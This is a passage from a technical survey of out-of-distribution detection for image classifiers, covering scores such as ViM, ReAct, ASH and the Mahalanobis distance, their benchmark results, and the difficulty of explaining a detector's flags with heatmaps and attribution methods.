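Wang and colleagues first move the origin of the feature space so that the logits no longer need the bias b. They then find the d directions in which the training features extend furthest from this origin. These directions span the principal subspace, and the residual r(z) is the length of the part of the feature vector outside it. For a network with 2,048 features, they use d = 1,000, which leaves 1,048 directions for the residual. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced the NINCO photographs, follows the same rule and uses d = 512 for networks with at least 768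 but fewer than 2,048 features.

The next step turns the residual into a logit for an imaginary "unknown" class:

f_0 = α r(z)

The constant α is the training images' average largest logit divided by their average residual, which puts the new logit on a similar scale to the old ones. ViM appends f_0 to the K real logits, applies a softmax, and uses the probability p_0 of the unknown class as its score.

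This is simpler than it looks. Replacing p_0 with log(p_0 / (1 − p_0)) doesn't change the order of the images, and gives

s(x) = α r(z) + E(x)

ViM is therefore energy plus a penalty for leaving the principal subspace. In the two-feature example with d = 1, that subspace is the z₁ axis, the residual is |z₂|, and α is about 5.6. The point (3, 0) scores about −4.5, (9, 0) about −22.5, (3, 5) about 23.7, and (0, 0) about 3.8. ViM now correctly ranks (3, 5) as the most unusual point, but it still ranks (9, 0) as the most familiar because the residual only measures displacement outside the subspace.

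The results on BiT show how the two parts complement each other. The first two columns each cover one OOD set, and the averages are over four sets.

| Score | Textures, AUROC | Plants and animals, AUROC | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Residual alone | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 56% |
| M | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 53% |
| ViM | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 41% |

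Texture images lie farther outside the principal subspace than the other OOD images, with an average residual of 8.2, so the residual detects them well. The photographs of plants and animals have the smallest average residual of the four sets, at 4.7. Many resemble known classes and differ only in detail, which the residual cannot detect because it contains no information about classes. ViM ranked third on this set, behind two scores computed from the logits or softmax probabilities. On ViT-B/16, ViM improved only slightly on M, with an average AUROC of 0.962 compared with 0.960.

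Another way to combine logits and features is to measure how far an image is from changing its predicted label. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, compute the distance from z to the boundary between the predicted class and each other class, and average these distances. ID images tend to be further from the boundaries. The distances also grow with the distance from z to the overall mean of the training features, so they divide the average by that distance. In the two-feature example, the score is |z₁| / ‖z‖, and low values indicate OOD. The score is 1 for both (3, 0) and (9, 0) but only 0.51 for (3, 5). The boundaries depend only on W and b, so the score is sensitive to the null space only because of the division.

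### Clipping and pruning activations

Other methods leave the energy formula unchanged and alter the features before the final layer. OOD images can produce unusually large values in a few features, and these may raise some class's logit even when the rest of the image offers little evidence for that class. *ReAct* (2021) therefore clips every feature at an upper limit c:

z̄_j = min(z_j, c)

It then computes the logits and the energy from z̄. The limit c is a percentile of the feature values on ID data. With the 90th percentile, for example, 90% of these values fall below c and remain unchanged.

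Clipping limits how much a long vector can lower the energy, but it does not remove the effect. With c = 4, the point (9, 0) becomes (4, 0), and its energy rises from −22.5 to −7.5. This is still lower than the energy of the class mean, so the detector accepts the point. Changes to z̄ within the null space of W still do not affect the energy, because the new logits depend only on Wz̄.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes ASH, which removes a large part of an image's activations, slightly adjusts the rest, and then applies the energy score. This assumes that a few strong activations are enough to recognise a familiar image and that the many weak ones mostly add noise. The paper reports that ASH outperformed all contemporary methods on three in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution datasets.

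Both methods depend on how activations are distributed in a particular network. ReAct raised energy's average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 on BiT, but on RepVGG, another convolutional network, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.49, about chance. ReAct's clipping can also help scores that don't use logits. When Sun and colleagues applied it to their contrastive ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 fell from 38% to 26%.

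### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein compared all these scores on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the five sets, first for all 44 networks together and then for four of them. The contrastive network is a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss like the one described above.

| Score | All 44 | ResNet-50 | Contrastive ResNet-50 | ViT-B-augreg | SwinV2-B |
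|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 46.5% | 43.4% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 75.8% | 48.4% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 95.9% | 47.3% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Energy with ReAct | 51.0% | 99.4% | 42.1% | 36.0% | 30.9% |
| Energy with ASH | 90.7% | 80.3% | 40.6% | 94.9% | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 67.8% | 47.0% | 54.3% | 40.0% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 53.1% | 72.0% | 26.9% | 35.7% |
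| M | 42.5% | 49.5% | 95.5% | 25.7% | 41.6% |
| M, unit length | 34.9% | 52.0% | 44.5% | 28.3% | 26.7% |

The Mahalanobis score with unit-length features has the best average by a wide margin. Of all the methods Müller and Hein tested, it was the best on 30 of the 44 networks, and its relative version was the best on another six. The energy score did no better on average than the softmax baseline it was meant to replace.

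The nearest-neighbour score had a higher FPR95 than M with unit-length features on all 44 networks. Both use scaled vectors, so the Gaussian model seems to do less harm than its critics feared, at least when the features have the same length. Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, it gives less weight to directions in which training images vary widely, and it averages over all the images of a class, which makes it less sensitive to individual neighbours. Averaging may be the more important advantage, because ignoring the covariance lowered AUROC by only 0.004 in Kim and Yoon's comparison.

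ASH did far worse than its original results had suggested. Random scores would accept 95% of OOD images at this threshold, and ASH accepted more than that on 25 of the networks. It improved on plain energy for all four ResNets, and was the best method on the contrastive one, but it improved on energy for only one of the other 40 networks. This is probably because a ResNet's last features come from ReLU units. They are never negative, and a value near zero means that a pattern is absent, so removing small values loses little. In most of the other networks, features can be positive or negative, and a small or negative value may be just as informative as a large positive one.

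ReAct was less extreme. It lowered energy's FPR95 on 32 networks and raised it on 12, including three ResNets where FPR95 ended up above 99%. The average improvement of two percentage points is therefore a poor predictor of how ReAct will affect any one network.

These averages also depend on which networks Müller and Hein chose. Most of the 44 are transformers or recent convolutional networks, and only four are ResNets, the family used in much of the earlier work. Müller and Hein note that most of the OOD sets contain some ID images by mistake, which raises the measured FPR95 of a good detector. On NINCO, which has no such images, unit length improved M by an average of 10.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 over all five sets.

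### Why the order changes

Which score performs better can differ even between two networks with the same architecture. On the standard ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues, which classifies ImageNet with 75% accuracy, energy had an FPR95 of 58% and M had 87%. On the ResNet-50 in the table above, which has 81% accuracy, energy had 96% and M had 50%. The two comparisons share only some of their OOD sets, but that is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. Training recipes that raise accuracy often discourage very confident outputs, for example by blending pairs of images and their labels. This affects the level of the logits, which is what energy measures.

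Training also affects the lengths of feature vectors. In the Gaussian model, M and energy differ mainly by the quadratic term, so which of them works can depend on how length relates to familiarity. On the contrastive ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues, ID images had longer vectors than OOD images. This tends to help energy, but it makes ID images look less familiar under M. If the contrastive network in the table has the same property, that would explain why M accepted 95.5% of OOD images there and energy only 47.3%. Scaling the vectors to unit length lowered M's rate to 44.5%, which supports this explanation. On ViT-B-augreg, where the lengths vary little, M was the best score in the table and scaling made it slightly worse.

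Another factor is how much of the useful variation in the features reaches the logits. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They grouped the OOD sets as near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. Within each group, they compared OOD images only with ID images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so flagging misclassified ID images did not improve a score's results.

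On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were most consistently among the best scores for near-OOD images. For more distant images, the best scores included Liu and Qin's distance to the decision boundaries and other scores based on directions in feature space. On the transformer, the best scores were often those that measure the part of the features that a low-dimensional description leaves out, such as ViM and the residual alone.

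The alignment between class means and weight vectors may explain this. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the mismatch between the two, where 0 is perfect alignment. On VGG-13, it was between 0.03 and 0.13, so the directions that separate the classes were nearly the same as the ones the logits use. These directions may be the most informative for detecting a new class that resembles a known one. On the transformer, the mismatch was between 0.85 and 1.27. Its features probably retained much from pretraining that the final layer did not use, so scores that measure features outside the main directions had more information to draw on.

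In the same study, M with unit-length features beat plain M in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but was rarely among the best scores on these smaller datasets. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other. M also improved on the convolutional networks in 50 of 64 comparisons when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions in which the features varied most. Dividing by small variances had apparently amplified noise in these networks, whereas in others the low-variance directions hold much of the signal.

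Which score does better depends as much on the OOD images as on the network. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Ghosal and colleagues found that energy had a lower FPR95 than the nearest-neighbour score on near-OOD images (51% compared with 58%) but a higher one on far-OOD images (28% compared with 18%). Near-OOD images share most of their features with the known classes, so a weak or ambiguous class logit may be the best available sign that an image is OOD. Far-OOD images often activate combinations of features that no training image has, and distance scores detect these even if the logits look normal. Distance and residual scores will therefore do better in an evaluation with many textures, while logit scores may do better in one with unfamiliar species.

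Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that measurements of neural collapse helped them choose scores for closely related convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, this approach did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

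## Unusual features and out-of-distribution inputs are different things

Benchmarks rank detectors by how well they separate one collection of images from another. Someone who relies on a classifier may want to know something slightly different about an image, and the term "out-of-distribution" tends to blur three questions:

- Origin: does the image come from a different distribution than the training data?
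- Unusual features: are its features or logits unlike those the network computes for ID images?
- Error: will the network give it a wrong label?

Suppose a network classifies aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Four images could get these answers:

| Image | Different origin | Unusual features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pencil drawing of a cat, labelled "cat" | Yes | Yes | No |
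| Cat mostly hidden by a curtain, labelled "truck" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cat on top of a truck, labelled "truck" | No | Yes | Debatable |

Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists four threats that can cause a classifier to make errors: the input's features are ambiguous, the training labels near the input are noisy, there is little training data near it, or its class was absent from training. Only the last makes an input OOD by definition.

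Li and colleagues argue that feature scores such as M measure whether features are unusual, and logit scores measure how uncertain the network is about which known label applies, but neither measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. They call OOD detection with classifiers trained only on ID data "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

### Why ID data can't settle an image's origin

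Suppose a share π of all inputs is OOD, and let p and q be the densities of ID and OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD is

P(OOD | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

This probability rises with the ratio q(x)/p(x). A detector fitted to ID data can at best estimate p, so its score must either omit q or rely on an assumption about it.

Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A detector that uses the exact ID density flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector whose ID mean is set far too low flags only large values. It describes the ID data very poorly, but its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible here.

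The exact density is still a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know on which side the OOD values will lie. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the exact density would still reach 0.86, while the detector that flags large values would fall to 0.08. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove more generally that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter.

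One could supply the missing q by training the network with an extra class for unknown objects. Li and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 whose known classes were keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unknown objects. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The user also has to decide which differences count. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. An exact density over breeds would rate a typical dog 100 times less likely than a typical cat, which doesn't help someone who only wants to detect other species. Li and colleagues conclude that the right level of detail depends on what the user means by OOD.

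### Overlapping features

In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but when they used M to detect dogs, the AUROC was only 0.537. In a plot of the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, since features that distinguish animals from vehicles were enough to identify the cats.

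A three-class network is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also examined two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on all of ImageNet. For each network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out images. Even after training on OOD examples, which no real detector has, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method.

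That claim is too strong, because the classifier is linear. If OOD features surrounded the ID features, no flat boundary would separate them, but a distance score could. The test also covers only the penultimate features, and earlier layers may retain differences that later layers discard. For example, the multi-layer version of M did far better than the last-layer version on medical images. The linear classifier therefore gives a useful estimate of how much information the last features contain, but some detectors could outperform it.

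The features often contain information that M doesn't use well. Li and colleagues pooled the ID and OOD features and computed M from only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the pooled features varied most. Choosing the best number for each OOD set raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. On the transformers, this nearly closed the gap between M and the linear classifier, so most of M's avoidable errors there came from irrelevant directions. The relative distance and ViM, which rely on ID data alone to select directions, brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

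On one transformer, ViT-S/16, the 32 chosen directions helped M detect the new classes of ImageNet-OOD but made it worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. Tuning M on one kind of unfamiliar image may therefore make it worse at detecting others.

Modelling the ID features better can also make detection worse. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, the Gaussian model fitted new ID images increasingly poorly, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

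### Ambiguous photographs and confident mistakes

Logit scores depend on the same features, so they can't separate cats from dogs either if the features overlap. They also have trouble with the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes but have only one official label. A network's output can reasonably be uncertain for such a photograph, even though it is ID. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and tested whether logit scores could tell them from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

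The opposite mistake occurs when a network is confident about an OOD image. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had in real trucks. On ImageNet networks, all the logit scores they tried were close to chance at detecting images from "striped", one category in a collection of textures.

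They also tested 14 networks on three OOD sets. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. The maximum logit, the entropy of the probabilities and the energy each accepted more than 60%. The largest network, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained on a huge web collection, still accepted between 45% and 56% of ImageNet-OOD, depending on the score.

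These two kinds of failure reinforce each other. The 5% of ID images that the network is most uncertain about determine the threshold, and these probably include ambiguous photographs. The more uncertain the network is about these photographs, the more uncertain it has to be about an OOD image before the detector flags it.

Label uncertainty describes the softmax baseline well but energy less well, because energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The acceptance rates above show that this extra evidence is often too weak to help.

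More sophisticated measures of uncertainty don't necessarily solve the problem. Bayesian methods and ensembles try to isolate uncertainty about the network's parameters, which should be large where training data are scarce. But this uncertainty shrinks everywhere as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs don't become rarer. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and its OOD detection got worse as they added ID data.

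### The familiarity hypothesis

In their 2022 familiarity hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer proposed that the maximum logit detects new classes mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network recognises new ones. A network trained on cats and trucks has features for fur, ears and wheels. A photograph of a teapot activates few of them, so every logit stays low. The same reasoning should apply to energy, which is usually close to the maximum logit.

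They found the expected pattern in a DenseNet trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On average, an image from a known class had about ten features with activations above 1, and an image from the other four classes had about six.

To find out whether the missing features described the object or its background, they trained a classifier on eight object classes, including dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. They then blurred the object in each ID image and left the background sharp. They counted a feature as responding to the object's presence if blurring weakened it, and to the object's absence if blurring strengthened it.

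A logit is a sum of contributions w_kj z_j, where w_kj is the weight of feature j for class k. The shortfall of an image's logit is therefore a sum over features of

(average contribution of feature j on ID images of class k) − w_kj z_j

Dietterich and Guyer grouped these terms by the sign of the weight and by how the feature responded to blurring. The table shows the result for the OOD image with the lowest maximum logit.

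| Feature responds to | Weight | Share of shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of object | Positive | 6.23 |
| Absence of object | Negative | 1.11 |
| Presence of object | Negative | 0.13 |
| Absence of object | Positive | 0.05 |

The first two groups, which the hypothesis predicts, account for 98% of the total. If the image had strongly activated features that count against the predicted class, the third group would instead have been large. Across all 857 OOD images, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the OOD images that the detector scored as most familiar, the first group's features contributed even more than in an average ID image.

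The hypothesis also predicts specific mistakes. Hiding a known object should make an image look new, and blurring the objects in the ID images lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, although the blur is itself unfamiliar and may explain part of the drop. An image with a familiar object next to a new one should pass as familiar, because the familiar object supplies all the expected features. New classes that closely resemble known ones should also pass. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap": the more a new class resembles a known one, the more confidently a network tends to confuse them.

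A network trained on more classes should learn more features whose absence can reveal a new object. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100. Adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. The added classes also gave the network nine times as many training images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more classes from that of more images.

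Their prediction about M has held up less well. They expected the maximum logit to detect new classes better than M, because each logit has its own feature weights, while M gives a feature the same importance for every class. The maximum logit did better in all five of their comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for example, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.60 for M. But on the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested later, M had a lower average FPR95 than the maximum logit, even before they scaled the features to unit length.

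M also treats missing features differently because it squares each displacement from the class mean. An unusually strong feature therefore raises the score as much as an equally large shortfall. In principle, M can react to unfamiliar combinations of features, including those in the null space, which do not affect the logits. Yet it can accept an image in which nearly all features are missing, as Müller and Hein found with all-zero feature vectors. The familiarity hypothesis thus explains the maximum logit well, and probably energy too, but it only partly explains M. A narrower version applies to all three scores: none can respond to a new pattern unless that pattern changes a feature the network computes.

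### Detecting errors instead

Users may care less about where an image comes from than about whether they can trust the network's label for it. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes defining the task this way. A detector should reject an image x if the network's predicted label f(x) differs from the correct label y, and accept it otherwise. It should then reject every image from a new class, because the network has no correct label for it. For images of known classes, the right decision depends on the network, so a detector may need to accept a drawing of a cat for one network and reject the same drawing for another.

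Averly and Chao illustrate the need for this with two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet in the standard way and the other with CLIP. They used the maximum softmax probability to detect covariate shift, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images.

| Shifted images | Standard, accuracy | Standard, accepted | CLIP, accuracy | CLIP, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 24% | 66% | 36% | 78% |
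| Art and other renditions | 36% | 72% | 61% | 92% |
| Photographs selected to fool classifiers | 0% | 82% | 23% | 90% |

If a detector's job is to flag every shifted image, the CLIP network is worse on all three sets. But it also classifies more of the images correctly, and flagging those would discard correct predictions. The same problem affects some of the evidence against logit scores. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. SNLI has the same three labels, so the model may have been able to judge many of the accepted examples correctly.

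Under this definition, label uncertainty becomes relevant. If u(x) is the probability that an image belongs to a new class, and p_max is the probability that the predicted label is correct given that the class is known, the probability of an error is

u(x) + (1 − u(x)) (1 − p_max)

The softmax estimates p_max but not u(x). Averly and Chao's results fit this. They compared five scores, including energy and ViM but not M. The maximum softmax probability was best at catching misclassified ID images on every network, and generally best at separating correct from incorrect predictions on shifted images. No score was consistently best at detecting new classes.

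Their definition also changes how to set the threshold. Misclassified ID images tend to have unusual scores, so a detector that only has to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images can use a stricter threshold. With the stricter threshold, all five scores accepted a smaller share of new-class images, and the softmax baseline improved the most.

The model-specific view therefore answers much of the objection about ambiguous ID images. If the network mislabels the cat on top of the truck, a flag is useful even though the photograph is ID. The view doesn't help with the dogs that a network confidently labels "truck", because the detector should have caught those errors. In the table above, the standard network misclassified all the photographs selected to fool classifiers, and the detector still accepted 82% of them. (These photographs were selected for confident errors, so the acceptance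 rate on ordinary errors should be lower.) The objection about overlapping features also still holds, because a detector that can't distinguish dogs from cats can't identify which "cat" labels are wrong.

### The record on benchmarks

Another reply is that a score can be a useful sign of an image's origin without measuring it. Most of the detectors in earlier sections do far better than chance on most OOD sets.

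Some near-OOD classes are easier to detect than the dogs, which had an AUROC of 0.537. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) fine-tuned document classifiers, leaving one document type out of training each time. M detected the missing type with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, even though memos, forms and résumés share many features.

Balachandran also shows that a flawed benchmark can cause a poor result. In one test, M detected memos with an AUROC of only 0.56, and another detector did worse than chance, at 0.33. The memos had been in the training data, so it was correct to score them as familiar. After retraining without memos, the two detectors reached 0.94 and 0.91. Such a leak can't explain the result for dogs, because Li and colleagues' network had been trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

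But the same study supports part of their criticism. Across 19 settings without a leak, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, using measurements of how the network responded to small internal changes. No detector fitted only to ID data matched this performance. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.88, while the ID-only detectors stayed between 0.51 and 0.60. The measurements contained the information needed to separate the inputs, but identifying the relevant part required OOD examples.

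Larger networks reduce the gap but don't eliminate it. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that more accurate ones generally detected OOD images better. Some of the best results on ImageNet-OOD came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of those OOD images. Such pretraining helps if users submit images that resemble the pretraining data, but these results are weak evidence of how well the networks detect classes they have never seen. Even with the large DINOv2 network, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

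Benchmark results show that these scores are useful, but their success may still depend on which OOD images are tested. Good average performance on textures, scenes and plants doesn't guarantee that the scores will detect the next unfamiliar class.

Even when a score correctly flags an input as OOD, it doesn't show what kind of change occurred. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) used a CIFAR-10 classifier to score images of butterflies and handwritten digits, as well as flipped or adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images. Mahalanobis and energy scores separated these sets from ordinary CIFAR-10 images with high AUROCs, but the scores of the different OOD sets overlapped heavily. Inferring from the scores which set an image came from was much less accurate than detection.

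They also prove that any single score has this limitation if different inputs can share the same value. Suppose half the images with a score of 5 show black cats and half show white cats. Replacing the white cats with more black cats that score 5 changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores. Two images can therefore get the same flag, with the same score, for different reasons, though the proof doesn't imply that natural shifts also leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

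## Why a detector's decision is harder to explain than a class label

Researchers designed most explanation methods for class labels, and Choi and colleagues point out that a method that works for labels may not work for a detector's flags. There are five reasons to expect flags to be harder to explain, though each faces a serious objection. A flag has no named alternative to contrast it with, it can result from missing features, and the usual tests of an explanation alter the image, which itself affects the detector. A single score can also have many causes, and the correct reason for a flag is rarely known, so there is rarely anything to check an explanation against.

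### No named alternative

A person who asks why a network labelled an image "dolphin" usually has an alternative in mind, such as "seal", and that alternative determines which features matter. Suppose the features are a dorsal fin, whiskers and grey skin. Their weights are 2, −1 and 1 for dolphin and 0, 2 and 1 for seal, and the image has feature values of 3, 0 and 4. The logits are then 10 for dolphin and 4 for seal. The fin accounts for the entire difference of 6, because grey skin adds 4 to both logits.

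This image has an energy of about −10, and the grey skin's contribution to it doesn't cancel out. If images of ordinary dolphins have energies near −15 and the detector flags this one, we want to know why its energy isn't lower. The answer depends on whether we compare it with an average dolphin image, an average training image or the most similar image that the detector would accept.

This difference comes from the training data. The network was trained on examples of both dolphins and seals, but a detector fitted only to ID data is fitted without any OOD examples. "OOD" therefore doesn't name anything that could have produced the image.

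Arguably, it is easy to find something to compare a flagged input with. The Mahalanobis score already uses the mean of the nearest class. Choi and colleagues average the concept scores of in-distribution images that the detector correctly accepts, and compare a new image with the average for its predicted class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) builds the comparison into the score by measuring how far an input is from its counterfactuals, which are altered versions that the classifier would label differently. These counterfactuals also help explain why the detector flagged the input.

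These comparisons work well if the network has chosen a sensible class. If it labels a teapot "dolphin", a comparison with ordinary dolphins will show that the image has no fin and no sea. This doesn't help an operator much, and a comparison with "truck" would give a different but equally true list.

### Missing features leave nothing to mark

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, logit scores detect new objects mainly because familiar features are missing. A heatmap can't mark a missing feature, such as a wheel, because it only assigns values to locations in the image.

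Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, shows how this goes wrong. A convolutional layer produces feature maps A^k, each of which is a grid of one filter's responses across the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of an output over each map to get a weight α_k, then combines the maps:

heatmap = max(0, sum over k of α_k A^k)

*InFeR* (2025), a paper on visual navigation, applies this formula to an OOD score instead of a class output, so the method can run on detectors. But suppose the score is energy and the detector flags an image of a truck because its wheels are hidden. The wheel filter has a negative α_k, because a stronger response would lower the energy. Its activation map is zero everywhere, so it adds nothing to the heatmap. The filters for the cab and windows respond, but they also lower the energy, so the formula replaces their negative total with zero. The heatmap is blank or marks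 only features that raise the energy, and doesn't show that the wheels are missing.

Many flags result from something visible, such as an ink mark on a medical photograph, which a heatmap can highlight. Missing features are harder to show on a heatmap than to explain in other ways. Dietterich and Guyer calculate how far each feature's contribution falls below the class average, which can produce a list of the missing features but not their locations. The list is useful only if people can tell what the features mean.

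### Do heatmaps differ for unfamiliar inputs?

Choi and colleagues doubt that an operator could skip explaining the detector and instead look for differences between ordinary class heatmaps for OOD and ID images. They cite *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which tested 15 attribution methods on several kinds of model failure.

Adebayo and colleagues made heatmaps of clothing pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset with a network trained on that dataset. They then made heatmaps of the same pictures with networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. They compared the maps by visual similarity (1 for identical maps) and by the correlation between their pixel rankings.

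For the clothing and digit networks, the plain gradient gave a visual similarity of 0.70 but a rank correlation of only 0.001. Integrated gradients, described below, gave 0.69 and −0.003. The maps looked fairly similar but ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. A few methods were exceptions, such as guided backpropagation, which had a rank correlation of 0.51. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss that a network was processing images it had never been trained to recognise.

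The experiment never compared heatmaps for ID and OOD inputs on the same network, so it doesn't settle whether they differ. That comparison matters because an operator usually has one network and many inputs. The heatmaps also explained class outputs, not an OOD score.

*NERO* (2025) makes the more relevant comparison, between attribution maps for ID and OOD medical images of the digestive tract. It reports that the ID maps had strong, focused responses around anatomical landmarks, while the OOD maps were weaker and more diffuse. One would expect this if familiar features were missing. But the visual evidence consists of a few examples and the four most relevant channels for each class, so it doesn't establish that a person could reliably tell the two groups apart.

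People may not use heatmaps much when they judge a model. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier and showed them images, predicted labels and heatmaps. When the dogs belonged to breeds the model had not learned, participants rejected the model because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may depend on the task, since people can recognise dog breeds for themselves. An operator who receives a flag without a label has no predicted class to compare with the image.

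### Reference images and masked copies

To measure how much a part of an image contributes, a method has to estimate what the score would be without that part. Integrated gradients does this with a reference image x̄, often a black one. The contribution of pixel i is

(x_i − x̄_i) × (average of ∂s/∂x_i along the straight path from x̄ to x)

The contributions of all pixels add up to s(x) − s(x̄), so they explain only the difference between the image's score and that of the reference image x̄. A black image is a reasonable reference for a class label if it gives the network little evidence for any class, but it is a poor one for the Mahalanobis score M, because plain-colour images can score as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs.

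Suppose a black image has an M of 400, a typical training photograph 1,000 and a flagged photograph 1,300. Measured from the black image, the contributions for the flagged photograph add up to 900, but 600 of this would also appear in the heatmap of a typical photograph. Only the remaining 300 relates to what made the flagged photograph unusual, and the heatmap doesn't separate the two.

Energy can have the opposite problem. If the black image has an energy of −3 and the flagged photograph has an energy of −5, the contributions add up to −2. The heatmap then shows why the photograph looks more familiar than a black image, but the operator wanted to know why it looks unfamiliar.

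Other methods alter the input many times and record how the output changes. LIME generates random variations of the input and fits a linear model to the results. Practical versions of SHAP replace some of the input's features with values from other examples. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object that these artificial inputs don't come from the classifier's training distribution, so its behaviour on them is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

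Covering part of an image to test its influence on a decision can produce an image unlike any in the training data. This is a side effect for a classifier, but a detector is designed to react to such images, so its reaction to the covering can outweigh the effect of removing what is underneath. Suppose a detector flags images that score above 25, and a photograph of a dolphin next to a beach umbrella scores 30. Covering the umbrella with a grey rectangle raises the score to 34 because the training images contain no grey rectangles. The umbrella then appears to have lowered the score by 4, even if it was the reason the detector flagged the photograph.

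Li and Ting propose a definition of attribution that forbids artificial inputs. One version of SHAP meets this definition by retraining the classifier on every subset of the features, which would take about 65,000 classifiers for only 16 features. Li and Ting's method, DFAX, uses only unaltered data and compares how common a feature's value is in the predicted class with how common it is in the other classes. But the definition also assumes that the input to be explained comes from the same distribution as the training data. A correctly flagged image comes from a different distribution, so no method can meet the definition for that image.

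One partial remedy, expected gradients, uses training images as references instead of a black image, so the contributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the average training score. This corrects the total, but the paths still pass through blends of two photographs, which are unusual images themselves.

*Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) cuts the image into overlapping square crops, 224 pixels wide and 24 pixels apart, and scores each crop separately, which avoids both masks and references. It then colours each region by how far its score is above or below the detector's threshold. The colours can show which regions look unfamiliar on their own, but not an unusual combination of ordinary parts, such as a dolphin in a living room, if no single crop contains enough of both. Crops also differ from typical photographs, so a patch of plain sky may get an unusual score even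 if the whole image is ordinary.

### Keeping explanations within the distribution

Another remedy is to consider only the altered copies that an OOD detector accepts. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies how much computation this adds. In the paper, inputs are lists of zeros and ones, f is a two-class classifier, and π is a detector that outputs 1 for inputs it accepts.

One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees the label whatever values the other features have. For a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, a few pixels may guarantee the label "0" among all images of digits. If meaningless images also count, those pixels may no longer be sufficient, because some strange arrangement of the other pixels could produce the label "1". The restricted version of the question therefore ignores every arrangement that π rejects.

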